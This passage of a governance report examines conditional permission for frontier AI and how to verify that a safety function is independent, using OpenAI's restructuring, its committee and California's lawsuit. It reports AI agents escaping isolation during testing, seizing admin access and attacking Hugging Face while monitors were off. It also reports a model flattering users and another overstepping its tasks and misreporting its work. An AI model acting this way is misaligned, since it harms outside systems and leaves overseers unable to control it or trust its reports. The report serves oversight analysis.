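# Conditional permission to deploy frontier AI, and how to verify that a developer's safety function is independent

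## Permission, separation and verification: the basic terms

Under conditional permission, a body with the power to refuse an activity allows it only while stated requirements are met. Aviation authorities, nuclear regulators and international lenders have used such arrangements for decades. In artificial intelligence, the applicant is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, and the body that can refuse may be a government, a court, a customer or a business partner. That body can require institutional separation, which means that the staff who judge whether a model is safe, and those who guard it against theft, answer to someone other than the teams that train, run and sell it. If it does, it also needs verification, a check by someone other than the developer that the separation exists and works.

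### A release decision

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the launch, results generally looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test, which measured the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version. But some of the in-house experts who talk at length with each new model before launch thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had tests that could block a launch, but most were about direct harm by malicious users and none tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The company weighed the testers' unease against the test results and decided to launch. By 27 April the model was visibly flattering users and feeding their anger and doubts. OpenAI, which later called the launch "the wrong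 call", started a full rollback on 28 April that took about a day.

OpenAI did not report that any tester had asked for a delay. Suppose one had written a memo saying the update should wait two weeks, while the product lead wanted it out on Thursday. If the product lead sets her pay and can move her to other work, she has a reason to soften the memo or never send it. If she belongs to another department but the product lead can launch over her objection, she sends the memo and the update ships anyway. If she can halt a launch but sees only the results that the product team forwards, she will rarely know when to use that power.

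Developers sometimes shelve a model over safety concerns, as OpenAI did in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what work it had done. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a company with a financial stake in the launch should not be the one to make it. Outsiders also cannot tell from such a decision whether the safety head had the power to stop the launch or the chief executive happened to agree.

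Insiders disagree about which of these is closer to the truth. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before he resigned. According to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote in October 2026 that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. An outsider cannot settle the matter from these two statements alone, which is a practical reason for asking for other evidence.

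### The four parts of a conditional permission

Every conditional permission has four parts:

- the activity it covers;
- the condition the applicant must meet;
- the evidence that the applicant meets it;
- the consequence if the applicant fails.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). His request has all four elements. The activity is product development, the condition is a set of safety standards, the evidence is the third party's approval, and the consequence is a court order to stop. How well this arrangement works would depend almost entirely on who the third party is and what it gets to see.

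Vague conditions fail when inspectors need evidence that they have been met. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of practices for developers, recommends defining risk thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Conditions about a developer's organisation should meet the same standard. Two inspectors could disagree over whether safety staff are "independent", but they would quickly agree on whether anyone below the board can dismiss the head of safety, because the employment contract and the board's rules settle it. The document also advises developers to fix their mitigations in advance and prepare to pause if those are missing. Fixing the consequence early matters because, after a failed check, the body deciding what to do faces a finished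 product and customers who are waiting for it.

Evidence about a developer varies in strength. The easiest kind to produce is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true, which the recipient may be unable to check. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works within the developer, with access to internal models, records or staff, and can test such a statement against what people there do. Under delegated authority, a regulator lets employees of the regulated company exercise the regulator's power on its behalf, as American aviation authorities did with Boeing's staff. Delegation brings expertise to the review, but the reviewers work for the company under review, so their own independence is also in question.

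### Which activity, and for how long

A deployment permission can cover use inside the company, release to the public, export to another country, or supply to a named customer. Each exposes different people. Internal use exposes the company's own systems and whatever they can reach, while public release exposes anyone a user can harm. An export permission depends on who may use the model abroad. When a permission covers one customer, the grantor can examine that customer's purposes and staff as well as the model.

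Developers' own rules already treat some of these activities differently. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy, as excerpted by METR, requires safeguards before deployment once a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whatever the release plans. Jain made a similar distinction after the GPT-6.1 decision. In a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain said that development inside the company must be safe too, but that shipping to users brings "an extremely high bar".

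Internal use therefore gets the lighter check, though it has already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped containment during testing, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A condition attached only to public release would not have applied to that test.

Permissions also differ in whether anyone can take them back. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on servers it controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Whoever grants permission to publish weights therefore needs all the evidence beforehand. A renewable permission can require evidence again, for example when the developer trains the model further or connects it to new tools. The UK government suggested fresh risk assessments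 for both changes.

A developer's organisation can change as well as its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists and that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Both sides accept that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk went to senior staff within existing teams. Whichever description is right, a customer who had approved OpenAI's arrangements in June would have needed to review them again in August.

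### Five dimensions of separation

"Independent" refers to several features of an organisation, and a company can have some but not others. Five matter most for a safety or security function.

| Dimension | One-line test |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Can the head of the function reach the board without passing through anyone who answers for launches or revenue? |
| Power to stop work | When the function objects, does work stop until someone above the operating teams overrules it on the record? |
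| Budget and staffing | Can an operating manager cut the function's people, pay or computing time during a dispute? |
| Access to information | Can the function obtain a log or test result that the operating teams have not chosen to send? |
| Control of technical systems | Can the operating teams release a model or switch off its monitoring without the function's consent? |

Corporate auditing offers a benchmark for the parts of this list that cover reporting lines, budgets and information. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) model, first issued in its current form in 2020, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, funds the audit plan and meets the auditor privately without management. Auditors also get unrestricted access to people, resources and data. The model doesn't give them power to stop a launch or control over technical systems, because their job is to report on management's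 decisions, not to make them.

Those two gaps are serious for a frontier model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates and override controls among the things an auditor should examine. A written rule that safety staff must approve every release does not prevent an unapproved one if a product engineer's own credentials are enough to push the model to users. An inspector can test this by asking such an engineer to attempt a dummy release without approval.

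Budget is the hardest of the five to assess from documents. A company can keep a safety team's headcount the same while doubling the number of launches the team must review, and an organisation chart will not show the change.

### Safety and security can pull apart

The safety function judges whether a model's behaviour and possible misuse are acceptable. The security function protects models, systems and data from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Either function can fail while the other succeeds. For example, a well-protected model may still deceive its users. METR's comparison of twelve policies treats the two separately, and finds that eleven cover securing model weights and all twelve cover deployment safeguards. The Hugging Face breach involved both functions, because the models' behaviour was the threat and the failure to contain them was the security problem.

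The safety and security functions conflict most often over access. Letting more people outside the company inspect a model and its records improves safety but weakens security. Gomez and colleagues write that auditors produce better findings when they have more technical access, but that this access also raises the risk of a leak. They propose compromises such as tiered access, time limits, and a "clean room" where auditors can read material but not remove it.

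In a dispute over that boundary, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accuses them of passing sensitive information to an outside review group, among others, without following the proper procedures, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian report from October 2026. The researchers wrote to the board that they had acted within their duties, and the company denies firing people for raising concerns. It is not clear from the public record who is right. The central question is who decides when a confidentiality rule conflicts with an outside safety review, and here the employer decided. A separation condition therefore has to name the person or body that settles conflicts between the two functions. OpenAI's board has a single Safety and Security Committee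 for both. If the only person above both functions were an executive responsible for launches, that executive could choose whichever answer suited the schedule.

### Two meanings of "the teams operating the model"

A condition may require safeguards to be independent of "the teams operating the model". This can mean the developer's own teams that train, run, ship or sell the model and whose managers measure them by speed, capability or revenue. It can also mean an outside operator, such as a ministry or a company, that uses the model for its own work while the developer keeps the safeguards.

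The second reading matters more as governments become customers. Mother Jones lists OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies with military agreements with the US Defense Department. Officials at a ministry that runs a model may want a filter loosened or a monitor turned off for a mission, so the people who control the filter must be able to refuse the customer. If the developer's own staff run the model, the concern is instead pressure from colleagues to launch.

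The same contract clause can pass or fail depending on whether "operating teams" means the developer's own staff or a customer that runs the model. If a ministry cannot interfere with a developer's safeguards, but the safeguard staff report to the head of government sales, then someone who wants the contract renewed can still interfere. From here on, "operating teams" means the developer's own staff, and "outside operator" means a customer that runs the model.

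### Three lines of defence

Large companies use a standard term for these internal arrangements, the three lines of defence. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the resulting risks. In the second line, specialists in risk, compliance or security support, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applies the scheme to AI companies. He places research leads and product managers in the first line, where executives such as the chief technology officer have final responsibility.

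A team that reviews models before launch belongs mostly to the second line. The IIA says second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. It also allows a company to blend first-line and second-line roles, so a developer can adopt the three lines without separating its safety staff from its product teams. The rule for internal audit is stricter. Auditors decline to give assurance on work for which they were recently responsible, so an auditor who helped design a launch review should not certify it.

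The IIA's *Statements of Position* page lists a replacement text dated 8 July 2026. In *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, Mims (2026) finds that the new text keeps the core structure and discusses independence and coordination at greater length.

Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in which 75 percent said their organisation followed the three lines model, but he found no high-quality study showing that the model reduces risk. Its critics argue that second-line staff are too close to the people seeking profit, lack the skill to challenge them, and get only the information the first line gives them. Some add that several layers of responsibility let everyone assume that somebody else is watching. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett still recommends a third line for AI companies, but warns that it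 adds friction and that senior management can capture it.

### The cost of distance

The main objection to separation is that reviewers who stand apart from the work stop understanding it, and the people doing the work stop listening to them. IIA-Australia (2026) relays a warning from leaders in auditing that too much stress on independence has led some audit functions to isolate themselves. The GPT-4o episode strengthens the objection, because the people who noticed something wrong were experienced model designers who had spent hours talking with the model. A separate reviewer who read only the evaluation scores and A/B results would have had every reason to approve the launch.

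Defenders of separation reply that a reviewer can judge independently while working beside the people she reviews. The IIA says that auditors must interact with management regularly and that "independence does not imply isolation". For an AI developer, this could mean a safety reviewer who sits with the training team, attends its meetings and reads its logs as they appear, while someone outside the team sets her pay and her refusal goes to the board. By that standard, spreading specialists in biological or cyber risk across existing teams, as OpenAI has done, is compatible with separation if those teams' managers cannot punish or overrule them. Constantin points to a different drawback of this arrangement, that no single team now has a complete view.

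The reply is convincing about pay, dismissal and the final say, because a company can place all three outside the operating teams while the reviewer still works alongside them. It is weaker on the reviewer's loyalties. The critics of the second line whom Schuett cites worried that staff who work near risk-takers become more willing to take risks themselves, and no reporting structure prevents that. A reviewer who has spent a year helping a team fix its model may well want it released.

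## OpenAI's restructuring and its Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that included a safety committee outside the company's commercial board. This is the closest example in AI of a government making permission conditional on institutional separation. But the permission was for a corporate transaction, and the agreement does not require OpenAI to ask the state before it trains or releases a model.

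California Attorney General Rob Bonta had a say because OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and his office supervises charitable assets held in California. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. Under the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, the nonprofit kept a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the new corporation's directors, as well as the power to remove them. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. Below, "the Foundation" means the nonprofit and "the company" means the corporation that trains and sells the models.

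### The committee's powers on paper

The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body that would make recommendations to OpenAI's board, Carrier Management (2024) reported in May 2024. According to OpenAI, the committee later reviewed the safety assessment of o1, one of the company's reasoning models. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns.

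The memorandum made that authority a commitment to the state. Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Under paragraph 11, the committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the launch. This second power matters for faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. A committee confined to the thresholds would have had no grounds to act on that flattery.

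Paragraph 10 of the memorandum requires the committee's chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive. Paragraph 14 required one more Foundation-only director within a year. The memorandum does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on both boards, so most of them could also be responsible for the company's results.

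Under paragraph 8, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the shareholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to the committee's members.

This is stricter than an ordinary conflict-of-interest policy, which usually lets directors disclose an interest and carry on. It is also very hard to enforce, because a director who wants a launch for commercial reasons can usually find a mission reason too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have already published one. In a piece quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they argue that a safer future is one in which many people hold the power that AI brings. A director who believes this can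 sincerely cite the mission when voting for an early release.

The memorandum is strongest on two of the five dimensions of separation, the reporting line and the power to stop work. On budget, paragraph 13 requires the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The memorandum is weaker on information, because Kolter automatically sees only what the company's board sees, which executives largely decide, and the Foundation must make a reasonable request for any further access to research, models or employees. No paragraph gives the committee control of the technical systems that release a model, so a halt works only if company staff carry it out.

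Delaware's attorney general also cleared the restructuring, in a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain (2026) compares that document paragraph by paragraph with California's. The review's signatories, who come from the advocacy groups Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, criticize the deal as "a major loss for the public". They list a Delaware counterpart for each of the committee terms: the mission-only rule, the approval right, the separate chair, the power to halt releases and the second director. The only difference they note is that California alone gets notice before OpenAI moves a headquarters out of the state.

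### What the state can check

The California Attorney General obtained several ways of following what OpenAI does.

| Paragraph | What the state receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | The contract that sets out the committee's approval right | Promptly, and again after any material amendment |
| 11 | Notice of material changes to the committee's authority | In advance, with no minimum period |
| 17 | A public report on progress towards the mission | At least once a year |
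| 18 | Meetings with Foundation directors and with senior company staff | Twice a year with directors, quarterly with staff |
| 19 | Notice of a change of control, a new company mission, weaker Foundation shares or a headquarters move out of California | 21 days before the Foundation consents |
| 20 | Repayment for outside experts | Only when they review the events in paragraph 19 |
| 22 and 28 | OpenAI's own documents and statements about the restructuring | During the review that led to approval |

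Apart from the experts' work, all of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Under paragraph 28, the attorney general is "expressly and solely relying" on information that OpenAI has asserted to be accurate, which makes the evidence an attestation. The state can read the contract and confirm that the committee has an approval right, but the memorandum gives it no right to enter the company, question its safety staff or send in an assessor to find out whether the committee uses that right.

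If officials suspect that the company is withholding incident reports from the committee, they can raise it at the next quarterly meeting, for which OpenAI must provide "timely information" about its operations. They can also hire a specialist in AI security, but the state pays, because the Foundation covers experts' costs only for the corporate events in paragraph 19.

The memorandum is better drafted on those corporate events. If OpenAI sends an incomplete notice of a change of control, the notice does not count as filed. The state can demand more material, and the Foundation has to wait, so OpenAI gains nothing by withholding documents. A similar rule would suit model releases, preventing OpenAI from releasing a model until the committee had the full test results, but the memorandum does not include one.

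The light terms are defensible because an office that supervises charities is poorly placed to judge whether a model is safe, and the agreement gives that job to a committee with access and expertise. On this view, the state only needs to confirm that the committee exists and has its powers. But a committee can have every power in the memorandum and rarely use them, and from outside, the state could not easily distinguish that committee from one that had found nothing wrong.

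### Leverage after a one-time permission

Until he signed, Bonta could threaten to oppose a restructuring that OpenAI badly wanted. A completed restructuring is hard to undo without harming people who have since invested, so a threat to unwind it is weaker than the original threat to block it.

The memorandum still gives the state some leverage. Under paragraph 22, the promise not to object holds only if OpenAI left out no material facts, so the state could reopen the matter if it found that OpenAI had concealed something during the review. This does much less to address a committee that becomes passive two years after the approval. For later failures, paragraph 24 sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, paragraph 27 prevents either side from ending the agreement alone, and paragraph 28 reserves all of the attorney general's rights. The memorandum sets no fine, no deadline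 for fixing a breach and no automatic consequence such as a suspension of releases, which leaves the state with almost no options between a quarterly meeting and a lawsuit.

OpenAI may need California's goodwill again if it goes public. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that the company is considering an IPO in 2027. If the IPO changed control of the company or weakened the rights attached to the Foundation's shares, OpenAI would owe California 21 days' notice, and the experts' clause would apply. The attorney general would still need separate legal grounds to stop the IPO, and one that left the Foundation's rights unchanged might not require notice.

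### The committee in use

The best evidence that the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He told the court that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee delayed a model by asking for information or data before its final review. He said there had been no pushback.

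This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it rules out the most cynical view, that the committee exists only on paper. But the public does not know which models were delayed in the two cases, how long the delays lasted or what the company fixed in the meantime. Kolter also spoke of requests, and if the company agreed to all of them, nobody has yet seen what happens when an executive with a launch date refuses and the committee insists. A lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little that the company found hard to accept.

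OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing anything about its technology. For each major launch, it could state whether the committee approved the model as presented, required changes or delayed the launch, and if so by how many days. Not For Private Gain asks for a similar disclosure and for the text of the contract, because OpenAI has never explained which decisions count as "safety and security" ones. Without that definition, outsiders cannot know how much the approval right covers.

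The committee may also lack the staff it needs to oversee the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it with oversight, although it has hired people to give away money. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive. Part-time directors without their own analysts have to rely on summaries prepared by the company's teams. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The critics take this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not see the Foundation as an overseer. His testimony is weaker evidence than they suggest, and weaker than the lack of visible staff, because he was asked about staff for safety research, which nobody expects the Foundation to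 do.

The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company overlap heavily. Dina reports that in July 2026 OpenAI added the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, both banks are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Paragraph 15 of the memorandum calls for a majority of independent directors on the company's board, but that board decides who is independent.

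OpenAI met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who left the company in 2021 and helped invent a standard method of training models on human feedback. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment on the deal's first anniversary, acknowledges that the appointment met the memorandum's requirement about six weeks early, but suggests it was a publicity move during an uproar over safety. It also notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on the company's board as well.

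The change was larger than that count suggests, because Christiano also joined the committee, where one member has more influence than one of 11 directors has on the board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The memorandum gives the state very little evidence of that kind.

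OpenAI had not published its first annual report on the mission by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain expected one soon. There was still no news of one by 4 December, more than 13 months after the restructuring. Differences in drafting probably help explain why OpenAI has visibly kept its promise in paragraph 14 but not the one in paragraph 17. Paragraph 14 set a deadline and a result that anyone could confirm from a list of names. Paragraph 17 requires reports "at least annually" without specifying when the first year begins or what a report must contain, so OpenAI can still argue that it is not late.

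### The Hugging Face incident

The arrangement faced its hardest test so far in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of unreleased models. It ran them as about 1,200 agents, programs that pursue a task on their own. The agents escaped their isolated environments, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face over about two and a half days. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in.

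Staff had seen warnings for two months. The same review assembles them from OpenAI's technical report, a conference talk and press accounts:

- In May a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant.
- On 27 June the staff who responded to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".
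- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server.
- On 7 July, after a repair, the company resumed the tests.

OpenAI has also acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

It is not publicly known whether the committee knew any of this before the attack. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation that followed. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that Kolter had still not commented publicly on the incidents when Christiano joined. It describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

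The important decisions in July were whether to stop a test, how closely to watch it and when to restart it, and employees made them within days or hours. No release was at issue. The committee's formal authority could have covered these decisions, because paragraph 9 includes processes for "model development and deployment". In practice, part-time directors cannot rule on a crashed server over a holiday weekend, but they can set a rule in advance. For example, the rule could require that any escape from isolation stops the test until someone outside the research team agrees to resume, and that the committee is told within a day. OpenAI has not disclosed whether such a rule existed.

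Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of the incident. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. According to the record, staff missed or misread warnings, but they could have done so through haste, overconfidence or honest error as easily as through concern for profit. A rule about directors' motives is also poorly suited to judging an engineer's decision to restart an evaluation. The incident more clearly raises the question of whether the committee heard about the escapes in May and June. If it did not, it could not have used its powers, however broad they were.

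### OpenAI's staged safety reviews

OpenAI responded by changing how it trains and tests models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August the company had paused some of its most advanced work, tightened isolation and built monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also promised to revise its main safety policy.

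Under that policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The policy dates from April 2025, six months before the memorandum, and a year and a half later it still did not mention the committee's power to demand safeguards or halt a release. An employee who read only the framework would conclude that the committee can only observe the executives' decisions.

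In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets new laws. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version and says that it mostly covers models used outside the company, and that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, penalizes breaches of it. If this is right, OpenAI's promises about internal testing, which went wrong in July, have the least legal force.

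OpenAI gave a fuller account of its process on 18 November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages:

1. In research, staff train and test the model in isolated environments.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work.
3. In external deployment, customers and the public get it.

A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new isolation. The stage-by-stage reviews improve on a policy centred on release because they require a decision before employees connect a model to the company's own systems.

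The post is vague about who makes the decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. The word "may" could mean that minor cases are not escalated, or that the teams running a model choose which cases are. Neither review nor oversight amounts to the approval right that OpenAI promised California. To test the arrangement, an inspector could pick a model that recently moved from research into internal use and ask who signed off, who manages that person, and when the committee first saw the file.

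The memorandum does not cover technical control, but other parts of the new system do. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the November post, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a research team never built its own shutdown. A safety function needs this sort of mechanism, provided that safety staff can give the order without asking the team whose work they are stopping. The same article reports that OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network isolation on 20 September. Stopping for 11 days is a real sacrifice, but as with the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone could have forced OpenAI to do it.

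The company has also begun to write down its reasons before it proceeds with training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The eventual aim, which OpenAI calls aspirational for now, is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. Such documents would help the committee a good deal, because part-time directors can question a written argument far more easily than reconstruct one from briefings.

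OpenAI has continued to release models under these procedures. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to thezvi's account of the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026, two days before OpenAI's post. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and carrying on an unlawful business practice. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. No court has tested these allegations.

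Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum. The state sets out its theory of the case in the opening paragraphs without mentioning the memorandum or the committee. It blames "an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But it also names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company the Foundation is supposed to restrain, so the state is at least not treating the Foundation as uninvolved.

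Bonta has not explained publicly why he took this route, but the memorandum suggests some reasons. It sets no penalties, and its clearest power covers releases, whereas the harm came from a test. Proving a breach would probably require showing that the committee lacked its approval right or that directors weighed profits, and the evidence for either is inside OpenAI. Consumer and nuisance law let the state base its case on public statements and damage to outsiders. Paragraph 23 of the memorandum allows this because it leaves other litigation unaffected.

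The complaint's account of the state's investigation bears most on verification. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI then refused to give details of all of them, and that it answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR.

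OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major laboratory has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the company's response to the incident "extensive and transparent", pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own models broke into outside systems. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot with four outside evaluators.

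A court may take years to decide who is right about the subpoenas. But even by OpenAI's account, the state did not learn what it wanted to know from the meetings and notices in the memorandum. A year after the deal, Bonta's office still resorted to a subpoena to learn about the incidents, even though quarterly meetings were available. Officials may never have pressed the point at those meetings, whose content is secret. Either way, an agreement that required OpenAI to give the state incident reports would have spared both sides an argument about what it had to hand over.

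The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The total would be far larger if the judge counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an injunction. An injunction could impose requirements that Bonta did not obtain in 2025, such as a duty to report each escape to the state within days or an inspector with access to the company's records.

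## US government control of access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

California obtained promises about OpenAI's internal organisation but no direct say over its models. By contrast, in June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Federal officials then decided when the models could return and who could use them. As far as the public record shows, the officials asked about the models' safeguards and users, but not about whom Anthropic's safety staff answer to.

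### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was meant for the public and had heavy safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

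Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

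The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and from the Commerce letters as lawyers and reporters quote them.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and selected security partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by foreign nationals | No customers |
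| 26 June | Commerce exempts a list of organisations for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5 only) |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request | A small group of partners (GPT-5.6) |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both Anthropic models | No immediate change |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | Users worldwide (Fable 5) and approved US organisations (Mythos 5) |

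Published accounts differ on how long the restrictions lasted. Spencer Fane counts the 18 days the controls were in force, while *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) counts the 19 days until customers got Fable 5 back. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which first reported the 26 June decision, described the government as lifting its block on Mythos 5, but the licence requirement remained for every organisation that was not on the list.

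### The security case

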